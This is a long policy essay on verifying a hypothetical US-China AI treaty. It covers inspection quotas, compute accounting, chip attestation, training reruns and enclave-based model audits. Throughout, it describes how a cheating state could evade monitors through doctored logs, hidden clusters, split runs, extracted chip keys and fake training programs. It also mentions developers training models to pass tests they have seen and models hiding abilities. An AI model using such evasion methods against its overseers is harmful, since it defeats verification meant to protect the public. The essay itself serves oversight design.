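Members had an even stronger right in Syria's case. A 2013 Executive Council decision required the convention's secretariat to inspect any further site that a member identified as part of the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General judged this unwarranted or consultations had resolved the matter. The Council could not block such an inspection, yet no member ever asked for one. The secretariat instead investigated through missions that Syria consented to. Members had never negotiated terms of reference for these missions, so they depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and critics could more easily accuse them of bias.

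The power may still be useful, because a government that decided not to cheat for fear of a challenge would leave no record of its decision. States also still use the milder procedure in Article IX, under which a member must answer a request for clarification within ten days. In March 2026, Ukraine welcomed such a request to Russia from several states that had concluded that Alexei Navalny was poisoned in Russian custody (Ukraine, 2026).

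Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose inspections that don't require a state to make an accusation. They observe that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. Under their proposal, a global network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with readings that operators volunteer, and an anomaly in computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection. The Syrian case supports their observation, since no one used the 2013 inspection right even though it made inspections harder to block.

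An automatic trigger would raise false alarms. If the network checked 200 large data centres every week and wrongly flagged 1% of the readings, it would cause about 104 unnecessary inspections a year, and operators would soon demand a less sensitive trigger. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration to later work. An alarm could first lead to a question, with ten days for a reply, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and then to a visit only if the answer was poor. This would reduce the number of visits but give a cheat time to prepare.

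An automatic trigger also cannot force a state to admit inspectors. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, so no government had to make a formal accusation. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments then had to decide how to respond, and at that stage a great-power patron can still protect a violator.

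### Quotas and notice

New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in early 2026, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors used them for narrow tasks such as confirming how many warheads a deployed missile carried. With a quota, the inspected side knows how much disruption to expect, and the inspecting side has to choose its visits carefully. But a quota does not guarantee visits. The two countries stopped inspecting each other in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

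The 1963 dispute over whether a test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year shows how hard it is to derive a quota from technical facts. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. According to the article in War on the Rocks, both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language.

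If a hypothetical country has 50 unexplained tremors a year and one of them is a test, three random inspections have only a 6% chance of finding it, and seven have only a 14% chance. If five of the 50 are tests, the chances of finding at least one are about 28% and 55%. The difference between three and seven inspections therefore matters more when a country needs a series of tests than when it needs only one. Similarly, an inspection quota that would probably catch a laboratory breaking the rules repeatedly could easily miss one decisive training run.

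The same calculation works for data centres. Suppose a state declares 20 clusters, two of them are in violation, and inspectors visit six different clusters at random. The chance that both violating clusters are among the 14 they don't visit is 14/20 × 13/19, or about 48%, so the chance of visiting at least one is about 52%. With twelve visits, it is about 85%.

| Random visits to 20 declared clusters | Chance of visiting at least one of two violators | Chance of catching one if each visit to a violator has a 50% chance of exposing it |
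|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 15% |
| 6 | 52% | 28% |
| 12 | 85% | 51% |
| 20 | 100% | 75% |

The middle column assumes that the state can't predict which sites inspectors will choose and that inspectors never visit the same site twice. Under the second assumption, the state knows that a cluster inspected in January won't be inspected again that year. If inspectors choose from all the sites each time, any site can be inspected again, but the chance with twelve visits falls from 85% to about 72%.

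Inspectors who visit a violator will detect the violation only if it is visible when they arrive. Wasil and colleagues list concealed hardware and doctored logs as ways to defeat a data-centre inspection, and the last column shows how much these could matter. Inspectors may also miss the training run itself. If both violators train for the same three months and inspectors spread twelve visits evenly over the year, only three visits fall within the run. The chance of visiting a violator during the run is then 28%, though a later visit could still detect it if records of the run survive.

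These figures cover only declared clusters. Inspectors choose sites from the declared list, so they could visit all 20 every month and still miss an undeclared one. More routine visits may even encourage a state to move forbidden work to undeclared sites. The visits are still worth making, because they force a state that cheats to build and hide a separate site. Wasil and colleagues suggest several ways to look for one, including satellite images, power use, customs data, financial records and reports from employees. They add that a state might try to evade detection, for example by building underground, releasing waste heat into a large body of water or using older chips.

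The notice period determines how long a suspected site has to prepare. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state must receive at least 12 hours' notice before a challenge team reaches its point of entry. After the team arrives, the state has up to 108 hours to let it into the site, so five days can pass between notice and entry. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), access can come as early as 27 hours after arrival. The inspection may last 84 hours. While they wait at the perimeter, inspectors can log traffic and examine departing vehicles within agreed limits, but they may not search people or private cars.

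These rules suit chemical weapons, because moving munitions and tanks takes lorries and chemicals leave residues. They would also work for chips, since nobody could remove 30,000 of them from a building in five days without attracting attention. They would work poorly for model weights and logs. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and an engineer can delete a log in seconds. Cutting the notice from five days to one would hardly help, so the duty to preserve records would have to apply from the start of every large run, before anyone requested an inspection.

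### Shared clusters, split runs and rented chips

Suppose an intelligence agency uses 8,000 of the 40,000 chips in a company's cluster. If the agreement exempts the agency's share, the state can hide an above-threshold training run there, because 8,000 chips could complete one in about a year. If the agreement doesn't exempt that share, a rival's inspectors may learn what the agency is doing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not exempt secret sites from inspection. It lets the inspected state protect them by covering equipment, logging off computers or asking inspectors to choose a few rooms at random, but the state must then find another way to address the concern about its compliance. In trials at British government facilities, officials concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. In an AI inspection, however, logging off computers could keep inspectors from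 seeing the evidence they came for.

Limiting the size of the exempt share would be better. With 1,000 chips, the agency would need about eight years to complete an above-threshold run. Inspectors would only have to confirm that its share was no larger and had no link to other chips. The limit would have to cover all of a country's exempt chips combined, because 20 exempt shares of 1,000 chips could complete the run in about five months if linked. An agency that relies on AI might still refuse any useful limit, and the two governments would then have to accept the loophole or give up the agreement.

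A training run split across firms can break the agreement even if every site's records are accurate. Suppose three companies train the same model in turn, each using 4 × 10^25 operations before passing on the weights. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, but no company has passed it alone. The War on the Rocks article treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, whereas a secret cluster is a problem of detection. More inspections would not solve the attribution problem unless inspectors could trace the model from one company to the next.

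The threshold should therefore apply to the model, whoever trains it. A company that continues training existing weights would declare the operations already used to train them, and inspectors could check that figure with the previous developer. Inspectors would also need access to any organisation that worked on the model, since Wasil and colleagues warn that a state could finish development in an organisation not registered as an AI developer. Training a new model on another model's output is harder to classify. The new developer inherits no weights, so the agreement would have to specify whether the first model's operations count towards the threshold.

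Chips rented abroad may fall under three governments at once. A Chinese laboratory might rent chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company. Malaysia controls the territory, the United States can regulate the cloud company, and China can regulate the laboratory. When one state controls a site on another's territory, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the inspection request to name both states. This works because both are usually members of the convention. If only the United States and China had signed an AI agreement, Malaysia would have promised nothing, so the agreement would give inspectors no right to enter.

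The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles faced a similar problem because some American missiles were in Western Europe. The United States signed a separate agreement with the five host countries to let Soviet inspectors onto their territory. The United States and China could seek similar agreements with the countries that host large clusters. Belfield suggests a stronger incentive: countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. That would give countries that need more chips a reason to agree, but a country that already had enough could decline.

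Even without a host's consent, the United States could require the cloud company to hand over records. Belfield described US rules in 2024 that required companies to report large foreign computing jobs in their data centres, though President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. Such a requirement could reveal that a Chinese customer had rented 30,000 chips for three months. It would not apply to a cloud company from a fourth country with no US business, and inspectors still could not enter the building to check that the records were true.

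## Inspecting compute

Suppose the US-China example has become a treaty and inspectors are inside a declared data centre. To judge whether a run has passed the threshold, they have to find out how many chips the site holds, whether the chips have stayed there, how heavily they have been used and what they ran. Inspectors can count the chips with a list and a torch, but finding out what the chips ran requires equipment that engineers are still developing and brings inspectors much closer to the host's secrets.

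### Why visits alone could miss a run

A cluster of 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, has a peak speed of 5 × 10^19 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the cluster might achieve 40% of that speed, a share called its utilisation. At the resulting 2 × 10^19 operations a second, it would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. If inspectors come every 90 days, the operator could start the run the day after they leave and finish it about a month before they return.

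Irregular visits would help somewhat, because the operator couldn't plan around them. But if visits came at random, on average 90 days apart, a 58-day run would still have about a 53% chance of falling entirely between two of them. A visit every 50 days would put an inspector in the building at some point during the run. But the run could fit between those visits if the developer cut it to 29 days, either by doubling the size of the cluster or by switching to less precise arithmetic that doubled each chip's speed.

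The agreement therefore needs instruments that keep recording between visits, and records that the operator can't change without being detected. An inspector who arrives on day 90 can then examine what happened on day 20.

### What an inspector can check

| Check | Claim it supports | What else it reveals | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and serial numbers | The site holds the chips on its declaration | Size, suppliers and layout of the cluster | Usable now |
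| Seals and cameras | Nobody has moved or altered the chips since the last visit | Staff routines, repairs, deliveries | Usable now |
| Remote location checks | A chip is roughly where its owner declared it | Where the owner keeps its chips | Technically simple, but a state could probably fake the replies |
| Power draw | Chips were busy or idle at certain times | Timing of large jobs, breakdowns, efficiency | Meters exist; reliable conversion into operations does not |
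| Interconnection | The chips cannot work together on a large run | Network design | Probably achievable with small changes to existing equipment |
| Network traffic | The cluster ran the declared work and nothing else large | Possibly data, code and weights | Small pilots |
| Workload records | Each job was of a stated kind and size | Research plans and methods | Logs exist; proof that they are true and complete does not |

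Inspectors can check a random sample of the 50,000 serial numbers. If a tenth of the declared chips have gone elsewhere, checking 30 entries from the operator's list gives a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. Labels can be forged, however, so it also helps to know each chip's history. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose checking the location and owner of randomly sampled chips from manufacture to destruction. They concede that chips already in use would be a challenge, since inspectors would have to reconstruct their history. They also suggest checking a data centre's design during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

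Seals and cameras let inspectors check whether a count still holds after the day of the visit. Data centres already use security cameras. Inspectors could install tamper-evident ones and review the recordings on site, so that no video leaves the country.

A chip could also report its location by replying to a message from a server at a known place, which times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 500 km away. The chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. If an attacker extracts the key, another device can answer from the declared site while the chip works somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart (2024), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat this as the main security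 problem. MIRI believes that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their work, published in March 2026, the protections on current chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

Congress may require location tracking for exported advanced chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee passed the Chip Security Act in 2026, which would make the Commerce Department impose this requirement, and that senators added a companion version to the annual defence bill. Washington would impose the tracking as a condition of sale, and the buyer's government would get no matching right.

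A chip's location does not show who is using it. A November 2026 US rule addresses this for rented chips. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries must now identify their end users.

Power meters show when chips were busy, but it is hard to convert power readings into a count of operations. Baker and colleagues put utilisation at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the hardware, the type of work and how well engineers have set it up. They propose compute accounting, in which inspectors estimate how much work a cluster could have done and check whether the declared work accounts for nearly all of it.

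Suppose an operator declares that its 50,000 chips spent 90 days answering customers' queries, which took 9 × 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation the cluster could have performed about 1.6 × 10^26, so more than 40% of its capacity is unexplained. But if nobody can achieve more than 25% utilisation on such queries, the capacity was only 9.7 × 10^25, and the declared work accounts for 93% of it. Inspectors can therefore infer a large hidden job or none from the same readings, depending on the utilisation they assume. If they assume a high figure, they will suspect honest operators with inefficient software, but if they assume a low one, they could miss secret work. Baker and colleagues suggest helping inefficient operators to improve, but acknowledge that this would transfer technology to a rival.

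Analysts can also look for patterns in the power readings that distinguish training from answering queries. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably be difficult if a state is trying to disguise its work. It would be easier if inspectors could first see the code for some sample jobs and learn what patterns those jobs produce.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. In their example, each group of 128 chips has fast internal links but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection can carry questions and answers in text, but not the far larger updates that chips exchange during training. A single group would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations. Inspectors would check cables and network equipment without needing to see any code. The limit suits only sites not permitted to train large models, and it weakens as developers find ways to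 train with less communication.

Where fast links remain, inspectors could install network taps, which copy the data passing between machines. A tap between servers may receive 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it can store only samples. Taps between individual chips would show more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced and closely guarded components to fit them. If the operator encrypts the traffic, inspectors also need the key. According to Baker and colleagues, using such samples to work out exactly what a cluster ran is an unsolved problem.

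The operator's workload records are the easiest evidence to read but also the easiest to falsify. Much of the equipment described above is useful mainly for checking whether those records are accurate.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that declared clusters ran no other large jobs, and that there are no large undeclared clusters. A party that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these tasks inspectors do worst.

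They define a layer as a set of similar methods that could perform all four tasks without help from the others. They describe six:

1. Security features inside AI chips, which record what the chips ran.
2. Network taps, with separate computers to analyse the traffic.
3. Sensors for power and other physical signs, combined with reruns of declared work.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
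6. National intelligence work.

Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence need little new technology and could start soonest, but a small, loyal team might defeat them.

The chip features provide hardware attestation, a signed statement by a device about what it is or what it has run. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot allows only approved system software to load. That software records each job and signs the record with the chip's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed it. The operator could still delete a record to hide a job, so the chip also needs a protected counter. If the counter shows 42 and inspectors receive only 41 records, they know that one is missing.

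In principle this layer gives the most precise view of a chip's work, but its security record is poor. A graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after production. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

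External devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing clusters. Harack and colleagues think they might be ready after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside AI chips would take years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. External devices can also be simple enough for older factories to make, which would let both states supervise production. But the time needed to build a device is a poor guide to the time needed to solve the analysis problem or test the whole system against a hostile state.

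Six layers help most if they fail independently. Six independent layers, each with a 50% chance of missing a violation, would all miss it in only one of 64 cases. But network taps and power sensors would both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so one attack on those computers could defeat both layers. Baker and colleagues call the layers only "largely independent" and expect that states could circumvent the technical ones until research makes substantial progress.

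### Rerunning declared work

Inspectors can test whether a laboratory trained the model it claims to have trained by repeating some of the work. Power measurements cannot show this, however accurate they are. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at that moment. For each checkpoint, the operator gives inspectors a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the file. The hash commits the operator to that checkpoint without revealing the weights. Inspectors later choose a few intervals between checkpoints at random. For each interval, a trusted cluster loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the training with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

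A 58-day run with a checkpoint every hour has about 1,390 intervals. Repeating 14 of them, or 1%, takes 10^24 operations, which a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips could perform in about 29 days. Inspectors have a 77% chance of choosing at least one false interval if the operator falsified 10% of the intervals, and a 13% chance if it falsified 1%.

An operator may need to falsify only a few intervals to cheat. For example, it could join parts of several runs into one record that is false only at the joins. Rerunning randomly chosen intervals would probably miss the joins, so Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that take little compute on every interval, such as checking for abrupt jumps in the weights.

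A successful rerun can also be misleading. An operator might submit a "training" program that copies finished weights hidden in the data into the model. The program would give the same result every time, although no training took place. To prevent this, inspectors can require random starting weights and a random order of training data, and can check whether the model remembers the data it saw most recently. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. Random ordering does not work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning.

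A rerun can differ from the original even if the developer was honest, because the same program may give slightly different results on different hardware, or when run twice on the same hardware. The agreement therefore has to state how large a difference inspectors will accept.

Reruns cover only declared work, so inspectors would still need compute accounting to look for other jobs. In a year, the 50,000-chip cluster can perform about 6.3 × 10^26 operations, and a hidden run of 10^26 would take up about 16% of that. If inspectors check individual chips at random moments, and any check that lands on the hidden run exposes it, 18 checks would give them a 95% chance of catching it. If a check that lands on the run exposes it only one time in ten, they would need 188 checks. If the operator spreads the run evenly over 100 such clusters, inspectors would need about 1,900 checks, even if every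 check that lands on the run exposes it.

### Whose chips run the check

A rerun needs a cluster that both governments trust, but each may distrust the other's chips. In a check of a Chinese model, Beijing may fear that American chips contain a hidden circuit that copies the weights, while Washington may fear that Chinese chips contain one that reports a match whatever the result. Engineers look for such circuits by removing a chip's layers one at a time and scanning each layer. This destroys the chip, so they can examine only a sample of the cluster's chips.

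Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of the cluster between the inspecting side and the host. The inspecting side supplies and guards the chips, so it has reason to believe the result. The host controls the space around them, where it checks people for storage devices as they leave, blocks radio signals and allows out only a small amount of information, such as a pass or a fail. Even if a hidden circuit in the chips copied the weights, it would have no easy way to send them anywhere. The host would presumably also insist that the chips never leave.

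This arrangement is harder to use when the inspectors and the laboratory have different kinds of chips. The inspectors could ask the laboratory to convert its program to run on theirs. They could also simulate the laboratory's chips in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this would take about 10,000 times the normal amount of computing, which rules it out for all but tiny samples.

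Optical splitters have been proposed so that the host and the inspecting state don't have to share any electronics. A splitter is a passive piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre-optic cable, so that two receivers get the same signal. It has no circuits in which anyone could hide a function. At the boundary of the data centre, one copy of the traffic goes to the host's computer and the other to the inspecting state's computer. Because the inspecting state's computer receives sensitive material, the host lets it send out only hashes, and first compares them with hashes from its own computer. Inspectors can later pick a hash and require the host to produce the matching data for a rerun in a sealed room, where each side uses its own computer. If the computers' outputs differ, both sides know that something is wrong, though they may dispute whose computer is at fault.

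The scheme suits a data centre that answers queries, because each question and answer crosses its boundary. In training, most of the important traffic stays inside the building, and rerunning an interval of training may require a large part of the cluster. Developers can train on separate groups of chips that exchange updates only occasionally. This helps a cheating developer spread a run across sites, but it might also let inspectors rerun one group's work at a time.

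Small-scale practical tests have begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. At Lucid Computing, a start-up, a government-funded team is trying to defeat monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers and also publishes its negative findings. This is the builders' own account and includes no results. Success on one rack would not show that the same method would work on 50,000 chips run by an operator determined to cheat.

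### Physical access as a substitute for technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments don't have to wait for all this equipment, because more physical access can often take its place. If chips have no reliable way to report their location, inspectors can count them and install cameras. If chips have no reliable mechanism that keeps them out of a large training run, inspectors can limit the cables between them. MIRI thinks physical inspections could start almost immediately if an agreement allowed them.

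The argument is convincing for counting and locating chips but weaker for establishing what they computed, since an inspector standing beside a rack can't see its computations. Scher and Thiergart themselves think it is difficult to verify that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and they expect most of the methods they review to need years of research.

Cost is one objection. Votkinsk alone needed about thirty inspectors. If a country kept 500,000 chips in halls of 5,000, the same presence at each of its 100 sites would take 3,000 inspectors, about thirty times as many as the chemical weapons inspectorate has. Using cameras or moving chips to fewer sites would reduce that number. Instruments could also be expensive, since precise measurements might require a sensor for every chip, or millions of sensors in all. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

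Espionage is harder to solve with money. Visitors could learn how a laboratory arranges and connects its chips, or plant a device. Temporary access to code would also show them some of what the laboratory most wants to protect. Using access in place of technology therefore makes the transparency trade-off worse. Some disclosures may be tolerable. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that hosts escorted inspectors throughout their visits. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, explores the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries.

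A state could also evade inspectors by dividing a run among small sites. If it could link them without losing efficiency, ten sites with 5,000 chips each would finish in the same 58 days as one cluster of 50,000. This is why Scher and Thiergart would track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so new ones are fairly easy to track, but a state could still use older, undeclared chips.

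An agreement could reasonably begin with counts, cameras and limits on connections while engineers develop the other verification methods. Until those methods are ready, the parties should not claim that they can verify what a large, fully connected cluster has computed.

### A compute clause in plain words

For the US-China example, a compute clause might read as follows. All the figures are illustrative.

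1. This clause covers every chip that can perform more than 10^14 sixteen-bit operations a second, whatever its age and whoever owns it.
2. Each state shall give the secretariat a list of its covered chips by serial number and site, and shall report any move within seven days.
3. The secretariat may install seals, cameras, power meters and network taps of a design that both states have examined. Operators shall not obstruct them and shall report any failure within 24 hours.
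4. For every job above 10^24 operations, the operator shall keep the code, data and checkpoints for two years, and shall send the secretariat their hashes every day.
5. The secretariat may choose up to 1% of this work for rerunning in a facility that both states have secured. Only a pass, a fail or a request for explanation may leave the facility.
6. Inspectors may visit each site more often than its chips could complete a run above the threshold, unless continuous records cover the time between visits.
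7. Unexplained computing shall not exceed 5% of any site's capacity, or 5 × 10^25 operations a year across all of a state's sites.
8. If the records don't agree, the operator shall explain within ten days. If the secretariat finds the explanation inadequate, the state shall admit inspectors to the site and its records.

The first item specifies sixteen-bit operations because many chips work about twice as fast with eight-bit numbers, and an operator could otherwise choose whichever figure suited it.

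The seventh item would be the hardest to enforce. Five per cent of the 50,000-chip cluster's capacity is about 3.2 × 10^25 operations a year, so four such clusters could hide more than 10^26 without breaking their individual limits. The national limit of 5 × 10^25 closes that gap in theory, but for a country with 100 such clusters, it is less than 0.1% of total capacity, far too small a share for power meters to measure reliably. The two governments would then have to raise the threshold, accept the gap, or restrict the connections between sites so that nobody could combine the unexplained computing into one run.

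## Examining model weights without handing them over

Compute records can show how much processing went into a model, but not what the model can do. Suppose the United States and China add a rule to their agreement that no laboratory may release a model from a declared run until inspectors have tested whether it can break into computer networks unaided. Someone has to run the model for that test, and the laboratory will not want to hand over the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and notes that official and company statements increasingly treat the security of weights as a matter of national security.

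Inspectors can use the weights without holding a copy of them. How much use they need depends on what they want to establish.

### Four kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define the kinds of access as follows.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | That a capability or fault exists, if some query brings it out |
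| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | How often the model does something, with less guesswork |
| White-box | See and change the weights and activations (the numbers a model computes between input and output), and train the model further | Abilities the model normally keeps hidden, and what it represents internally |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documents and internal test results | Where a fault came from, and what the developer knew about it |

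A single successful test proves that a model can break into a network, but many failed tests don't prove that it can't. If a model misbehaves on one input in 10,000, an auditor who sends 3,000 random queries has a 74% chance of never seeing the misbehavior. The model may also refuse to help with an attack that it is able to carry out. With white-box access, the auditor can fine-tune the model (train it further on a few examples) to remove the refusals. If the model still fails the test, the auditor has better evidence that it lacks the ability.

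Casper and colleagues give another example, in which an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to suit the user's politics. Comparing its answers can only show that it didn't do so on the questions asked. But if the auditor trains a classifier on the model's activations and the classifier can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the model probably isn't using that information at all.

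Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs. They say it works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system would really behave. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, because the minimum may not be enough for every audit.

Researchers define "white-box" and "grey-box" access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box. An agreement that promises "grey-box access" could therefore lead to a dispute over whether fine-tuning is included, and listing the permitted operations would be safer.

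Charnock and colleagues also treat time as part of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an auditor can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

### Using the weights without keeping them

Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets auditors run any process on a model but not copy its weights. In their comparison of audit techniques, it allows everything that full white-box access does except copying. Having a copy would still make the auditor more independent, because a developer that holds the only copy can delete or alter it. An agreement that gives auditors a right to use the weights should therefore also require the developer to preserve the exact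 version tested.

Keeping the weights on the developer's server does not fully protect them. Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of activations, *h*, by a table of weights, *W*, to produce *y* = *Wh*. An auditor who records *h* and *y* for enough different inputs can solve for *W*. If *h* contains 8,000 numbers, 8,000 independent recordings are enough in principle. The rules therefore have to limit what the auditor may take away as well as what the auditor may open. At one megabyte of results a day, copying out the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model would take about 5,500 years.

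In the simplest arrangement, auditors work under supervision on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection, while the developer's staff run the systems. This needs little preparation, but the developer controls what the auditors can reach. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face breach could not query the main model involved.

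Auditors can work directly on the weights in a secure room, using machines with no outside connection. Charnock and colleagues collect safeguards from other industries, including accounts that expire, logs of every file opened, escorts and a ban on wireless connections for personal devices. For agreements between states, Harack and colleagues propose a facility that both governments have examined. A secure room suits open-ended work because auditors can follow up anything odd they notice. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be hard to confirm that the model in the room is the right one.

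The third arrangement replaces the auditor's presence with code that both sides have approved. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built one version, which works like this:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The sealed environment starts up, creates an encryption key and issues a signed statement of the software it is running. Both sides check the statement.
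3. The developer encrypts the weights so that only the environment can open them, and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the test.
4. The environment runs the test and releases a single overall result. A second signed statement ties that result to hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
5. The environment publishes the statement in a log that anyone can check.

Secrecy protects the auditor as well as the developer, because a developer that sees the test questions in advance can train the model to pass. Bucknall and colleagues think evaluators' need for secrecy has had too little attention.

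The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 12 cents on an unsealed AI chip, and was about 100 times slower. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that using a sealed AI chip adds under 7% to the cost of running a model of that size and almost nothing for one with 70 billion weights.

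Model size was a harder limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, still described confidential computing as confined to single chips, whereas a trillion-weight model would need at least ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published that August, describes a newer generation of chips that also encrypts the links between them. That helps with testing a finished model, which takes far fewer chips than training one.

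Developers have begun to use the method on their own models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, working with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, used an open-source model as a stand-in. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced tests of Gemini itself, in which evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the secret questions came from Singapore's AI safety institute and the industry body MLCommons. These accounts all come from the participants. Google also supplied the cloud on which the tests ran, an arrangement that a rival government would be unlikely to accept.

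A hostile state is a much harder opponent than a company that wants the test to work. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia did not design its sealed mode to withstand advanced physical attacks, and under a treaty the inspected state has the chips in its own building. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But this makes a leak more likely, because breaking any one of the systems exposes the weights. If an American and a Chinese system each have an independent 10% chance of being broken, there is a 1% chance that both are broken and someone could forge matching results, but a 19% chance that at least one leaks the weights.

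Inspectors who can run only approved code also can't adapt their tests as they go. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors who need to fine-tune a model or study its internals may do better in a secure room, because it would be complicated to agree in advance on every program they might want to run.

### Tying the tested model to the deployed one

A developer could pass the test with a weak model and release a stronger one. To prevent this, inspectors record a hash of the weights during the test. When a data centre later loads a model to serve users, its chips compute the hash again and sign it. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the environment that serves users shuts down if the hashes differ, and each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audit result.

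Inspectors can also tie the tested model to its training run by rerunning the last part of the training. Even an honest rerun may not reproduce the weights exactly, so they can't rely on comparing hashes. They would have to compare the two sets of weights directly inside the sealed facility and then take the hash from the laboratory's own file.

A model can behave differently even when its weights are unchanged, because a developer can change its standing instructions, its tools or the filters that block dangerous requests. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a Microsoft service whose published policy specifies the approved versions of the model, its instructions and the software that runs it. An agreement could require a hash of all three, together with the tools and filters.

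Any later training causes a mismatch, and so does compression, in which a developer rounds the weights to make the model cheaper to run. Inspectors can't tell from the mismatch whether the change was trivial or dangerous.

For compression, Schnabl and colleagues have the sealed environment create the smaller model and sign a statement proving that it came from the original. This doesn't prove that the two models are equally capable. Their compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one, though other settings also differed. For fine-tuning, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) has the provider commit to hashes of intermediate states during training, so that a sealed environment can later check the work by recomputing it.

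Even small changes to a model can call for a new test, because further training on a few harmful examples can undo almost all of its safety training, as Casper and colleagues point out. The amount of further training may be a reasonable guide to whether a model has gained new abilities, but it is a poor guide to whether the model still refuses to use the ones it already had. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change. This would be costly for a company that updates its model every week, so a short repeat test for minor updates might be the best compromise.

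### What experiments show about depth of access

Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated audits in November 2026 that give the best available figures on how much deeper access helps. The auditor in each is a probe, a small neural network that the researchers trained on examples with known answers. They ran every combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times.

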